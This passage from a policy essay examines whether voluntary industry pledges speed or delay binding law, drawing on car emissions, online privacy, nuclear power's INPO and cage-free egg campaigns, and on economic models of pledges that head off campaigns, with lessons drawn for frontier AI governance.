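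That is close to the maximum, because it assumes that governments would have passed the law in the 1990s. Germany, which has a large car industry, fought hard for weaker terms even in 2008. A more cautious estimate starts from the promise's checkpoint, an average of 165 to 170 grams in 2003. Carmakers met it, but a straight line from 186 grams in 1995 to the target of 140 in 2008 passes through about 158 in 2003, so the industry could meet the checkpoint and still be well behind. With a stricter checkpoint, the Commission could have seen the problem and proposed a law in 2004, three or four years earlier than it did. A delay of three to nine years seems plausible, and the low end requires fewer doubtful assumptions.

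Average emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year from 1995 to 2008 and by nearly 5 grams a year from 2008 to 2015. The regulation explains only part of the difference. Recession and national car taxes also pushed buyers toward smaller cars, and carmakers got better at producing low laboratory test figures that their cars did not match on the road. Even so, this is the clearest case of harm from waiting, because governments already had a numerical goal and accepted a weaker promise instead of passing a law.

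### Online privacy

In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported on a survey of about 1,400 websites. More than 85% collected personal information, but only 14% told visitors anything about what they did with it. The agency warned that it would favor legislation unless the industry showed real progress by the end of the year.

Companies responded quickly. An alliance of large firms published privacy guidelines, and organizations such as TRUSTe let websites display a seal if they followed certain rules. That October, Congress passed a law to protect the privacy of children under 13 but left adults' privacy to the companies. In July 1999 the FTC advised against a broader privacy law for the time being.

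Less than a year later the agency changed its mind, and its commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law. In its survey of 2000, 88% of a random sample of websites posted some statement about privacy, but only 20% had at least partly adopted all four practices the agency was looking for: telling people about data collection, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. Only 8% displayed a privacy seal. Congress did not pass a law, and in October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, said the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing law.

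The companies' promises had some legal force, because the FTC can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception. This gave companies a reason to promise little or write vaguely. The threat of FTC action also did not guarantee that anyone was checking whether companies kept their promises. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out annual reviews of companies that held its privacy seals.

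By 2026 about 20 states had general privacy laws, starting with California's in 2018, but Congress still had not passed a national one. In 2022 a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor.

The promises of the 1990s were only partly to blame for this. They persuaded the FTC to wait in 1999 and gave opponents of a law an argument in 2000. Later, Congress was mostly stuck on other questions, such as whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. The early delay probably still mattered, because by the time those disputes arose, some very large companies depended on personal data and could afford to lobby to protect their use of it.

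In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) saw the same thing happening when the White House announced the first AI commitments, which she compared to a "handshake agreement". Griffin was an executive at Mozilla, which competes with some of the companies she criticized. But her comparison fits the privacy record in one respect, because a promise made while an industry is small can use up the period when a law would have been easiest to pass.

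### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. By the end of the year American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, grades them and spreads good practice. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' discovery that an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two to settle.

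Reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

INPO relied mostly on peer pressure but could fall back on the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO also used the NRC to help force out the top executives of a utility that had resisted it.

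Devanney, a critic of the NRC, credits insurance instead. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires every nuclear operator to help pay for a serious accident at any plant, so each has a financial reason to care how the others behave. The industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and uses the inspection results when it sets premiums. No law created INPO, as Devanney says, but a law did create the shared liability, and peer pressure and insurance were not enough in the cases where INPO turned to the NRC.

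The division of labor also delayed a binding rule, even though the voluntary program was a good one. In January 1983 a new law required the NRC to set training standards for plant workers within a year. The agency preferred to rely on INPO's training program and issued only a policy statement. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had wanted binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993, nine years late, and based them on the method INPO was already using.

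Critics thought the NRC generally relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, took its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Neither the NRC nor the industry prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid and left only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

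INPO's success may now be helping to justify weakening the regulator it has relied on. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a conference transcript, the agency's senior staff official said the industry's long record of good performance was the reason for "pretty ambitious updates" to the agency's oversight. President Trump had ordered an overhaul of the agency in May 2025, which the industry's lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, supported in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). Guerra and Khlaaf warn that nuclear regulators are losing their independence, partly in the name of an AI arms race.

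INPO is still the strongest of the four cases for voluntary action. Its inspectors knew things about running a plant that government inspectors often did not, and the NRC kept its power to close plants while INPO operated.

### Does AI meet the conditions for success?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can be important for AI safety because the labs have expertise and resources that can help with new risks. Five of its seven recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading labs founded in 2023, and the other two are for national regulators.

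Their conclusion seems right but limited, because they chose two industries in which industry groups had been central to improving safety and regulators can ground a plane or close a plant. The chemical industry would have been a useful third case. King and Lenox compared it with nuclear power and arrived at more specific conditions: few companies, limited competition, and informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The insurance arrangements that Devanney emphasizes are another candidate.

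AI easily meets the condition of having few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, far fewer than the chemical association's 180 or so members, so inspecting every lab would be manageable. The labs also share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster involving one lab's model would probably lead to demands to regulate them all.

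Competition is a much bigger obstacle. In 1979 most American electric utilities had local monopolies and could recover the cost of safety work through regulated prices, so they lost little by telling one another how to run a plant. An AI lab that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers and investors to a rival, and many of its best methods are trade secrets.

AI also lacks a federal regulator like the NRC. President Trump's 2026 executive order on frontier AI created a classified government assessment, but the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes the order as keeping regulation voluntary. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a stronger proposal, which would require labs to submit models to a federal evaluator before release. However, the evaluator could not block a model, and a lab could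 release its model if the evaluator missed a deadline.

The labs also do not insure one another. Some insurers now cover smaller AI failures, such as a chatbot's costly mistake, but ordinary policies generally exclude the largest disasters. Commercial cover for a single company also seems to be limited to around $20 billion. A mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's could give labs a reason to monitor one another, though lawmakers would probably have to require them to join.

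RAND, a policy research organization, reached a similar judgment about one part of AI safety, protecting models from theft and misuse. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power and chemicals. They rated self-regulation low on both security and likely compliance, industry-run certification medium-low, and government-enforced standards high. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They expected enforced standards to cost companies the most, and thought industry-run certification might win more sincere cooperation than government rules because companies would have helped write the requirements.

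## What did the cage-free egg campaigns achieve by pressing companies?

Industries and regulators designed most of the programs described so far. In the cage-free egg campaigns, animal welfare groups wrote the demand and pressed food companies to accept it, which is why Harris offers the campaigns as a model for AI safety advocates. The companies' pledges probably helped move tens of millions of hens out of cages, but their influence on law is much harder to establish.

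### How a campaign worked

A battery cage gives each hen less than half a square foot of space. An "enriched" cage is larger and has a perch and a nest. Cage-free hens live in barns, where they can walk around and scratch at litter.

Campaigners asked grocers, restaurant chains, caterers and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* lists this focus among the reasons for their success, because different groups had previously asked companies for different things. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gave $3 million to the American campaigns, so it was not a neutral judge. But it admitted that much of the success may have been inevitable after the first few pledges, which came before its grants.

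Advocates began in private, spending a decade getting to know decision makers at large food companies and holding yearly sessions to help the companies' buyers plan a switch to cage-free eggs. If a company refused, advocates tried to meet its managers again and show them the campaign it was about to face. Many companies gave in at that point. The rest faced petitions, protests outside their stores, videos of hens in their own supply chains and advertisements around their headquarters.

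Costco was one of the companies that held out. *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) recounts that a coalition started a public campaign against Costco in 2015 after talks failed, and published undercover footage from one of its suppliers. The company made its pledge that December. By September 2018, 89% of the shell eggs it sold in the United States were cage-free.

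Open Philanthropy credits "advocates" in general with both the friendly sessions and the protests, whereas Harris divides the groups into friendly and confrontational ones. Open Philanthropy says that advocates turned to pressure where cooperation failed.

Campaigners also targeted one sector at a time, so that each company could see its rivals signing. They started with caterers and then moved on to fast food. McDonald's made its cage-free pledge in September 2015, and Taco Bell and Wendy's followed within months. By the end of 2016, all 25 of the largest American grocers had pledged.

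### How many companies kept their promises?

By September 2025, companies had made more than 2,750 cage-free commitments worldwide and fulfilled about 1,400 of them, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*. Campaigners often quote a higher success rate of 92%, which covers only commitments with deadlines of 2024 or earlier. That figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of campaign groups, and Food Processing reported it in *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

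That is an impressive rate for promises that no law enforced. But the figure counts every pledge equally, however many eggs it covers, so a small restaurant chain can count as much as a national grocer. It also leaves out the commitments with a 2025 deadline, which made up over 40% of the total. In September 2025, companies reported that they had fulfilled only 16% of these, made some progress on another 27%, and made no progress on the remaining 58%.

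A company that reports nothing may still have switched to cage-free eggs, and the companies had more than three months left to do so. Some clearly failed, though. Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Ohlemeier (2026) reports in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* that campaigners found that Hershey and Campbell's had kept their pledges and that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had quietly withdrawn theirs.

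Other companies kept their promises in the West but backed away from them elsewhere. Unilever reports that all its eggs in Europe and North America are cage-free, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%. It has said it will drop its worldwide goal. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release, names nine other companies that had not confirmed meeting their 2025 pledges in Asia. One of them, the caterer Sodexo, has given itself until as late as 2035 in some countries.

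The number of hens is a better measure of what the campaigns achieved than the number of companies. Cage-free hens rose from 10% to 46% of the American flock in about a decade, and from 42% to 64% in Europe, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025). Early in that period, the largest American egg producers had predicted in a survey that most hens would still be in cages in 2025, which proved narrowly correct.

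After the main wave of cage-free pledges, the US Department of Agriculture estimated that they would affect about 225 million hens, not counting organic flocks. In June 2026 the country had about 127 million non-organic cage-free hens, or 56% of that number (USDA, 2026). This comparison slightly understates the progress of companies that met their pledges partly by using fewer eggs, but it also includes some hens that are cage-free because of state laws. The pledges had probably delivered about half of what they promised by the time most of them fell due.

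### The study of 44 countries

Some hens would have left their cages without company pledges, because of laws or shoppers' changing tastes. Mendez and Peacock, of the research group Rethink Priorities, tried to isolate the effect of pledges with data on 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. For each country and year, they recorded the share of hens in cage-free housing, the running total of pledges, whether a law against cages was in force, and how many birds avian flu had killed.

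Their model separates changes within a country from lasting differences between countries. If the Swiss have always cared more about hens than Americans have, for example, that should not distort the estimate. The researchers also checked for reverse causation, since a company might make a pledge because its suppliers were already abandoning cages. Protesters almost always target food companies rather than egg producers, so the researchers used the number of protest campaigns to isolate changes in pledges that were unlikely to have started with producers. They found no sign of reverse causation.

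On average, each additional pledge raised a country's cage-free share by 0.035 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). At that rate, the 16 pledges companies made in Canada in 2017 would have moved about 147,000 hens to cage-free housing. By 2022 nearly 500 companies had made pledges that covered the United States, which at the same rate would account for about 17 points, or roughly half of the rise in the American cage-free share. This extrapolation is crude, because an average across 44 countries may not fit the United States, which had the largest campaign. Karolina Sarek had earlier estimated that pledges accounted for between 2.1 and 10 points of the American increase up to 2018.

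The result depends a lot on the choice of model. Mendez and Peacock prefer a nonlinear one, partly because a share of hens cannot fall below zero or exceed 100%. In that model a law adds only 0.04 points, but the margin of error is nearly six points in either direction, so we can learn almost nothing from it about whether laws work. In their simpler linear models, the effect of a pledge shrinks to 0.014 points and is no longer statistically significant, while a law adds 5.2 points and is significant. Their reasons for preferring the nonlinear model seem good, but the study is not sound evidence that pledges work better than laws.

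It also treats all cage laws alike. Farmers in the European Union could obey the battery cage ban by moving hens into enriched cages, which would not raise the cage-free share. A stricter ban might have a much larger effect than the average law in the data.

Other gaps could bias the estimate for pledges in either direction. The researchers had no price data, so if cage-free eggs became more profitable as pledges accumulated, the estimate would overstate the pledges' effect. They also could not weight companies by the number of eggs they buy, which probably pushed the estimate toward zero. Growing public concern about hens could have produced both pledges and cage-free barns, and the model removes this influence only if it is stable within each country or common to all of them. The data end in 2018, before most of the pledges' deadlines. Mendez and Peacock disclose a relationship between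 their organization and The Humane League, one of the main campaign groups. They place "moderate confidence" in their findings, which seems about right.

### Which came first, the pledges or the laws?

| Year | Governments and voters | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | EU bans battery cages from 2012 but allows enriched cages | |
| 2005 | | Whole Foods and two other retailers make the first full US pledges |
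| 2008–2010 | California voters restrict cages, and legislators extend the rule to all eggs sold there from 2015 | |
| 2014 | A federal bill to require enriched cages fails | |
| 2015–2016 | Massachusetts voters ban the sale of eggs from caged hens | Most large US food companies make pledges |
| 2018–2019 | California, Washington, Oregon and Michigan pass cage-free laws | |
| 2021 | European Commission promises to propose a cage ban by the end of 2023 | |
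| 2025 | | Over 40% of pledges worldwide fall due |

The early laws helped the campaigners. California's rule on egg sales took effect on January 1, 2015, so producers who wanted to sell there had to reconsider their housing just as food companies were starting to ask for cage-free eggs. At the same time, the country lost about 12% of its laying hens to an avian flu outbreak. The outbreak narrowed the price gap between ordinary and cage-free eggs, and farmers replacing their flocks may have taken the chance to install cage-free housing. Because all of this happened within about a year, it is hard to say how much of the American shift to cage-free eggs came from the pledges.

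Advocates had also tried Congress before the main wave of company campaigns. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States and the egg producers' trade association agreed to seek a national law that would require enriched cages. The pork and beef industries lobbied against the bill because they feared similar rules for their own animals, and by 2014 it had failed. The campaigners then turned to food companies, and within two years they had won promises to give up cages altogether, which went further than the bill. This is probably the best argument from the episode for starting with companies, although California's law was already pushing producers to change when the companies made their promises.

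There is little evidence that the pledges led to later laws. Animal Charity Evaluators thinks corporate campaigns probably make legislation easier to pass, and cites American state laws and the EU's planned ban. But it relies on the views of movement leaders and outside experts, not on legislators' statements about the companies' progress. Voters passed the Massachusetts measure in 2016 and the California measure in 2018 directly, so neither had legislative sponsors who could have cited the companies.

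The content of the later state laws also does not show whether the companies' pledges influenced them. Like the pledges, these laws ruled out all cages and covered eggs from other states. But Mendez and Peacock trace these features to the lessons of California's first law, whose vague wording had let some producers switch to enriched cages. That law is at least as likely a source of the features as the pledges are.

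Pledges may also have helped by making a ban cheaper. By 2025 only 34.5% of the EU's hens were still in enriched cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). A leaked draft of the European Commission's proposal put the extra cost at about 0.3 euro cents per egg, a third of it from a separate plan to stop killing male chicks. As with automatic brakes, a rule looks affordable once most of the industry complies, though national cage laws in countries such as Germany and Austria also contributed to the shift away from cages.

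### Where codification stalled

The Commission made its 2021 promise in response to a petition with about 1.4 million signatures. It then missed its deadline, and the petition's organizers sued. On November 25, 2026, an EU court ruled that the Commission must publish a new timeline as long as it still intends to act. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) stresses that the court did not order a ban. The institute also worries that the ruling will discourage the Commission from attaching dates to future promises.

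The Commission had already announced in July that it would propose new rules for hens by the end of 2026, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). Officials expect to present them on December 9. The leaked draft would require new and refurbished buildings to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect but give existing producers 12 years to convert, so some hens could remain in cages until 2040. Britain plans to phase out enriched cages by January 2032 but has not finalized the plan.

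The Humane League (2026) counts ten US states with cage-free laws, but there is still no national one. Even after most large food companies had promised to go cage-free, the Trump administration sued to overturn some of the state laws. A federal judge dismissed its suit against Michigan, according to CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production* (October 2026). Another judge let the case against California continue but allowed the state to appeal immediately on whether the federal government had the right to sue, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*.

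### What made the demand winnable

Companies could work out in advance what the switch would cost. Industry analysts put the cost at $30 to $40 per hen, including construction and running costs, and expected the switch to take several years. For the 225 million hens covered by the American pledges, that comes to $7 billion to $9 billion, spread over thousands of products and about ten years. Food companies could pass some of this on to shoppers, and they did not have to stop selling anything.

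It was also easy to tell whether a farm had complied, because an inspector only had to check whether the barn had cages. Animal Charity Evaluators contrasts this with the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards for chickens raised for meat, which is harder to explain to the public and to check. But an outsider cannot see which farm supplied the eggs in a cake, so campaigners still depended on companies to report their purchases.

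Finally, campaigners had hundreds of possible targets and did not need any particular one to go first. If a grocer refused, they could win over its competitors and come back later. They could also leave alone, at first, the egg producers, whose names few shoppers know. Many producers resisted the change, but they could not easily ignore their largest customers. By the time of the campaigns, a handful of those customers bought a large share of the country's food. The eight biggest American food retailers have grown from 24% of the market in 1990 to 42%, so a few dozen pledges could reach most of the country's hens.

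## How can the same pledge open the way to a law or block it?

A pledge reduces the harm that a law would prevent, so campaigners and legislators have less reason to pursue one. It can also make a law easier to pass, for instance by showing that companies can afford what the law would require. The cage-free egg pledges may have had both effects, since they moved millions of hens out of cages and made a ban look cheaper. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what the companies promised and how likely a law already was.

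### From a promise to a rule

Legislators rarely know what a safety measure will cost, and the companies that do know have a reason to exaggerate. When one company adopts the measure voluntarily, its competitors have trouble calling it impossible. The economist Thomas Lyon gives the example of DuPont in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003). DuPont was the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used as refrigerants and aerosol propellants and damage the ozone layer. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, called for a 50% cut in production by 1999. The next year, after new evidence of the damage, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. In 1990 governments amended the treaty to end production by 2000.

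Lyon thinks a move like this can persuade politicians better than lobbying because it shows what a company really expects the change to cost. It also suited DuPont, which earned little on CFCs after its patents ran out and had a large lead in substitutes. But governments had seen the same new evidence as DuPont, so they might have tightened the treaty anyway. A leader's example can also mislead, since a change that is cheap for a company with a substitute ready may be very expensive for one without. Lyon warns that a government could adopt a rule mainly to help a domestic company, though he thinks the benefits of ending CFCs probably outweighed any loss of competition.

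Voluntary practice also gives legislators words to use. *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) points out that the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used terms that the industry had made popular, such as "red-teaming", which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The European Union's AI Act mentions model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety measures, but only in a recital, a part of the preamble with no binding force of its own. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, went further and required online platforms to have internal complaint systems, which social media companies had first set up voluntarily.

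A borrowed term can specify fairly little, though. Meta described the training data in the model card for its first LLaMA model but had not done so for LLaMA 2 when Gupta wrote. A law that required a "model card" without listing its contents would let companies keep choosing what to disclose. Advocates who hope a pledge will become law therefore have reason to care about its definitions, even if companies would behave the same way under looser ones.

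Some companies also ask for a law themselves, because they have already paid for a measure and want their competitors to pay too. At a conference in 2003, the head of Alcoa's energy division said the aluminum company had decided to testify in favor of mandatory climate legislation. Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, and it wanted any law that handed out emission permits to give credit for past cuts. The Bush administration was promising such credits to companies that acted early. The credits would be worth something only if the government later imposed limits, so a voluntary program was giving companies a reason to want a law.

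That stake was not enough, since Congress never passed a national cap on greenhouse gases. Lyon's article in Regulation still draws a useful distinction between companies that act alone and industries that act together. A company that acts alone usually wants an advantage over its competitors, and a law can increase that advantage. When a whole industry coordinates, as chemical manufacturers did with Responsible Care, its members usually want to protect themselves from new rules.

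A pledge can also lead to a law by failing. European regulators acted after carmakers fell behind on their promise to cut emissions. The promise set a number and a date, so the failure was hard to deny. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) rely on this possibility when they argue for governing AI mainly through private standards. They expect regulators to step in if the standards look inadequate, and they think companies will adopt rigorous ones to avoid this. But a promise to develop AI "responsibly" can hardly fail in public, because nobody can say what would count as breaking it. And even an obvious failure doesn't guarantee a law. In 2000, the FTC asked Congress for privacy legislation and didn't get it.

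### Old laws and voluntary standards

Some voluntary practices acquire legal force under laws that have nothing to do with AI. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it often looks at what others in the industry do. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, quotes a South Carolina appeals court that called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative" on this question in a case about a child's injury on a school playground. In a suit against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida likewise accepted that advisory guidelines count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence.

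This route could apply to companies that promised nothing. If most labs tested their models for a particular danger before release, a lab that skipped the test would have trouble defending itself after an accident. But the practice would have to be common. If only one lab in five took a precaution, the other four could argue that skipping it was normal, which might help their defense.

Courts can still demand more than an industry usually does. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, though few tugs had them at the time. Following a standard is not a complete defense either. Fryc cites a Tennessee case in which DaimlerChrysler followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn customers.

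Fryc concludes that voluntary AI frameworks are becoming de facto legal requirements. This seems premature, since the decisions he cites on industry standards mostly concern ordinary products and services, and courts have not settled how they will treat harm from AI. Negligence law also usually applies after someone has been hurt, and it gives a company little extra reason to prevent a disaster whose damages it could never pay.

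Deception law, which gave websites' privacy promises some force, can apply before anyone is harmed. The FTC has used it against companies it accused of misrepresenting what their AI could do. Mueller and Yoo suggest that government could also hold companies accountable when they claim to follow a standard and don't. But companies can still write vague promises, as many websites did, or withdraw a promise going forward. And a statement generally has to matter to customers before it counts as deceptive. Few people choose a chatbot based on whether the company tests for bioweapons risks, so a broken promise to do that testing might be a difficult case.

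Legislators can remove some of this uncertainty by naming a voluntary standard in a statute, but the effect depends on how they do it. Texas gives companies a legal defense if they follow a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, while California requires developers to disclose whether and how they use such standards. A defense encourages companies to comply but also protects them from lawsuits, so it could leave the public better or worse off, depending on how demanding the standard is.

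It therefore matters who decides which standards qualify. One New York bill would give the choice to the state's attorney general, but Fryc finds that most bills leave the question open. The bills on frontier models refer only in general terms to national or international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the largest labs write that consensus, they would decide part of what such a law requires.

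### Does it help to punish broken promises?

Deception law punishes companies that break a promise but not companies that never make one. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI race in which a similar arrangement works well, even though such a rule seems to give companies a good reason not to promise anything.

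In the model, pairs of developers compete for a large prize and choose whether to work safely. Safe work costs money in every round. Unsafe work is free and one and a half times as fast in the main simulations, but it may cause a disaster in which the unsafe developer loses everything it has gained. The most profitable strategies spread because developers tend to copy them.

Without promises, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is below a third, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because their extra speed more than makes up for the danger (at a third, the two balance, since 1.5 times a two-thirds chance of survival is 1). If the risk is above about 78%, safe work prevails without any help. Between those levels, developers would all be better off if they all worked safely, but they drift toward unsafe work because one that cuts corners can beat a careful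 competitor to the prize.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to work safely. The promise holds only if both agree to it, and a developer that breaks it is slowed down as a penalty. Developers willing to promise race at full speed against any that refuse, so refusing doesn't bring an easy win. This option made unsafe work rarer across most of the middle range. At low risk, developers openly declined to promise and went ahead quickly. Punishing all unsafe work, by contrast, made developers more cautious at low risk than is desirable in the model.

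The results were similar when an outside institution punished developers who broke their pledges. But when developers had to punish each other, and doing so slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some promised to work safely and then didn't. This supports backing AI pledges with real penalties, whether through contracts, as the researchers suggest, or through a regulator.

The model is much weaker evidence against regulating labs that refuse to pledge. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, so unsafe development can count as the better outcome even at a 30% risk of disaster. Almost nobody in the public would accept that risk if the disaster could harm them. The model also has no legislature, so it can't show whether pledges make a law more or less likely.

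### How much must companies promise to stop a campaign?

Economists who study how companies head off regulation usually begin with what a campaign for a law costs.

An invented example shows why that cost matters. Suppose an industry causes harm of 100, and a law would cut the harm to 20. A campaign for the law costs 30 in the same units, and the law passes with probability p if campaigners try. If voluntary action has already reduced the harm to H, a new law would gain only H − 20. A campaign is therefore worthwhile if

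p(H − 20) > 30.

If the law is certain to pass, companies have to cut the harm to 50 to make the campaign no longer worthwhile, because the law would then reduce the harm by only another 30, which equals the campaign's cost. If the law has an even chance of passing, cutting the harm to 80 is enough. In general, the campaign stops being worthwhile when the harm, H, falls to 20 + 30/p, where p is the law's chance of passing.

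| Chance that the law passes | Harm at which the campaign stops | Voluntary cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 60 | 40 |
| 50% | 80 | 20 |
| 37.5% or less | 100 | None |

So a weak threat of legislation produces a weak pledge, and a very weak threat produces none. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found much the same for a regulator that negotiates with a polluter while a law is possible but not certain. With a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides is always possible. The company generally agrees to do more as the law becomes more likely, and if the law is likely enough, the agreement can be as good as ideal regulation, though it may still fall short.

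Campaigners take no part in that negotiation, but they are central to the model of Maxwell and colleagues. In standard economic models, a company keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry unprofitable. In this model, the potential entrants are consumers who might enter politics, and companies keep them out by treating them better.

This makes heading off regulation sound fairly harmless. Lyon, who helped build the model, argued in *Regulation* that it usually is, because activists can still campaign if a pledge is too weak, using the resources they saved. The example partly supports him. With no pledge and an even chance that a law passes, campaigners would spend 30 and expect harm of 60, for a total loss of 90. With a pledge that cuts the harm to 80, they spend nothing and lose only 80.

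But average harm has risen from 60 to 80. The pledge looks good only because it saves campaigners 30 and the calculation treats their money and the victims' harm as the same kind of loss. That is reasonable if the campaigners are also the victims, like residents next to a factory. It is much less reasonable for AI, where a few organizations pay for the campaigning and the risk falls on nearly everyone. A donor who cares about the total risk should be willing to fund a campaign even if it doesn't pay in the model's sense.

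### Can a stronger threat bring a weaker pledge?

Companies can also promise nothing and hope the bill fails. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that this option can make a moderate threat of regulation less effective than a small one.

To see why, suppose instead that a campaign costs only 10 and that the cost to companies is the square of the cut, so each further cut costs them more than the last. The law's cut of 80 would then cost them 6,400.

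- At a 20% chance of passage, a cut of 30 stops the campaign. It costs companies 900, less than the 1,280 they would lose on average by taking their chances with the law, so they make the pledge.
- At 50%, they would need a cut of 60, which costs 3,600. Taking their chances costs 3,200 on average, so they pledge nothing and fight.
- At 80%, the cut they need is 67.5, which costs about 4,560 against an average of 5,120, so they pledge again.

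With these numbers, companies prefer to gamble whenever the chance of passage is between 25% and about 65%. Lyon and Maxwell therefore suggest that companies might take voluntary action early, hold off as the law becomes more likely, and act again when it is close to passing.

Campaigners are not necessarily worse off without a pledge in the middle period. When the law has a 20% chance of passing, the pledge would leave harm of 70. At 50% there is no pledge, but the average harm is 60 because the law passes half the time. The period without a pledge also disappears if campaigns are expensive enough, as in the original example, where a cheap pledge always stops a campaign.

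Uncertainty about how much a campaign would cost can lead companies to pledge more or less. In the simulations, the law would require a cut of 0.5 and has a 90% chance of passing. When campaigns were fairly expensive, uncertainty about the exact cost raised the best pledge from 0.32 to 0.37, because companies wanted to prevent even an unusually cheap campaign. When campaigns were cheap, the same uncertainty lowered the best pledge from 0.45 to 0.39. Preventing the cheapest possible campaign would have required a pledge as large as the cut in the law, so companies settled for preventing only an expensive one.

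Lyon and Maxwell therefore advise a group to be unpredictable if companies expect it to stay out of an issue, and predictable if they expect it to act. The usual advice is simpler. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat. The two views are compatible if "strong" means close to certain, but the threat that advocates pose is often neither close to certain nor remote, and the usual advice could then mislead them.

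### When a pledge changes the odds

Most of the routes from pledge to law work by raising the chance of passage, which so far has stayed fixed. In the original example, with an even chance of passage, companies cut the harm to 80 and the campaign stops. Now suppose the pledge also proves that the measure is affordable and gives legislators a text to copy, and the chance of passage rises to 0.9. A campaign would then gain 0.9 × 60, or 54, for a cost of 30, so it would be well worth restarting. To prevent that, companies would have had to cut the harm to about 53.

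Almost any increase in the chance of passage would restart the campaign, because companies in these models promise just enough to stop it. A company that wants to avoid a law therefore has a reason to prefer promises that are hard to copy, with few numbers and little information about costs. Advocates who want a law should ask for promises that are easy to copy, with more numbers and cost information, even if they have to accept a slightly smaller cut. A lab that publishes its test procedures and their costs may do more for a future law than one that runs better tests without publishing them.

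A pledge can also make a law less likely. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a law that passes only if a regulator works to persuade the legislature. When a company has already solved part of the problem, the regulator gains less from the law and has less reason to put in that work, so the law is less likely to pass.

This could allow a nearly empty pledge to stop a campaign for a law. Suppose companies cut the harm only from 100 to 95, but the regulator relaxes and the chance that the law passes falls from 50% to 38%. The gain from campaigning falls to 28.5, just below its cost of 30. If the chance had stayed at 50%, the gain would have been 37.5 and the campaign would have gone ahead.

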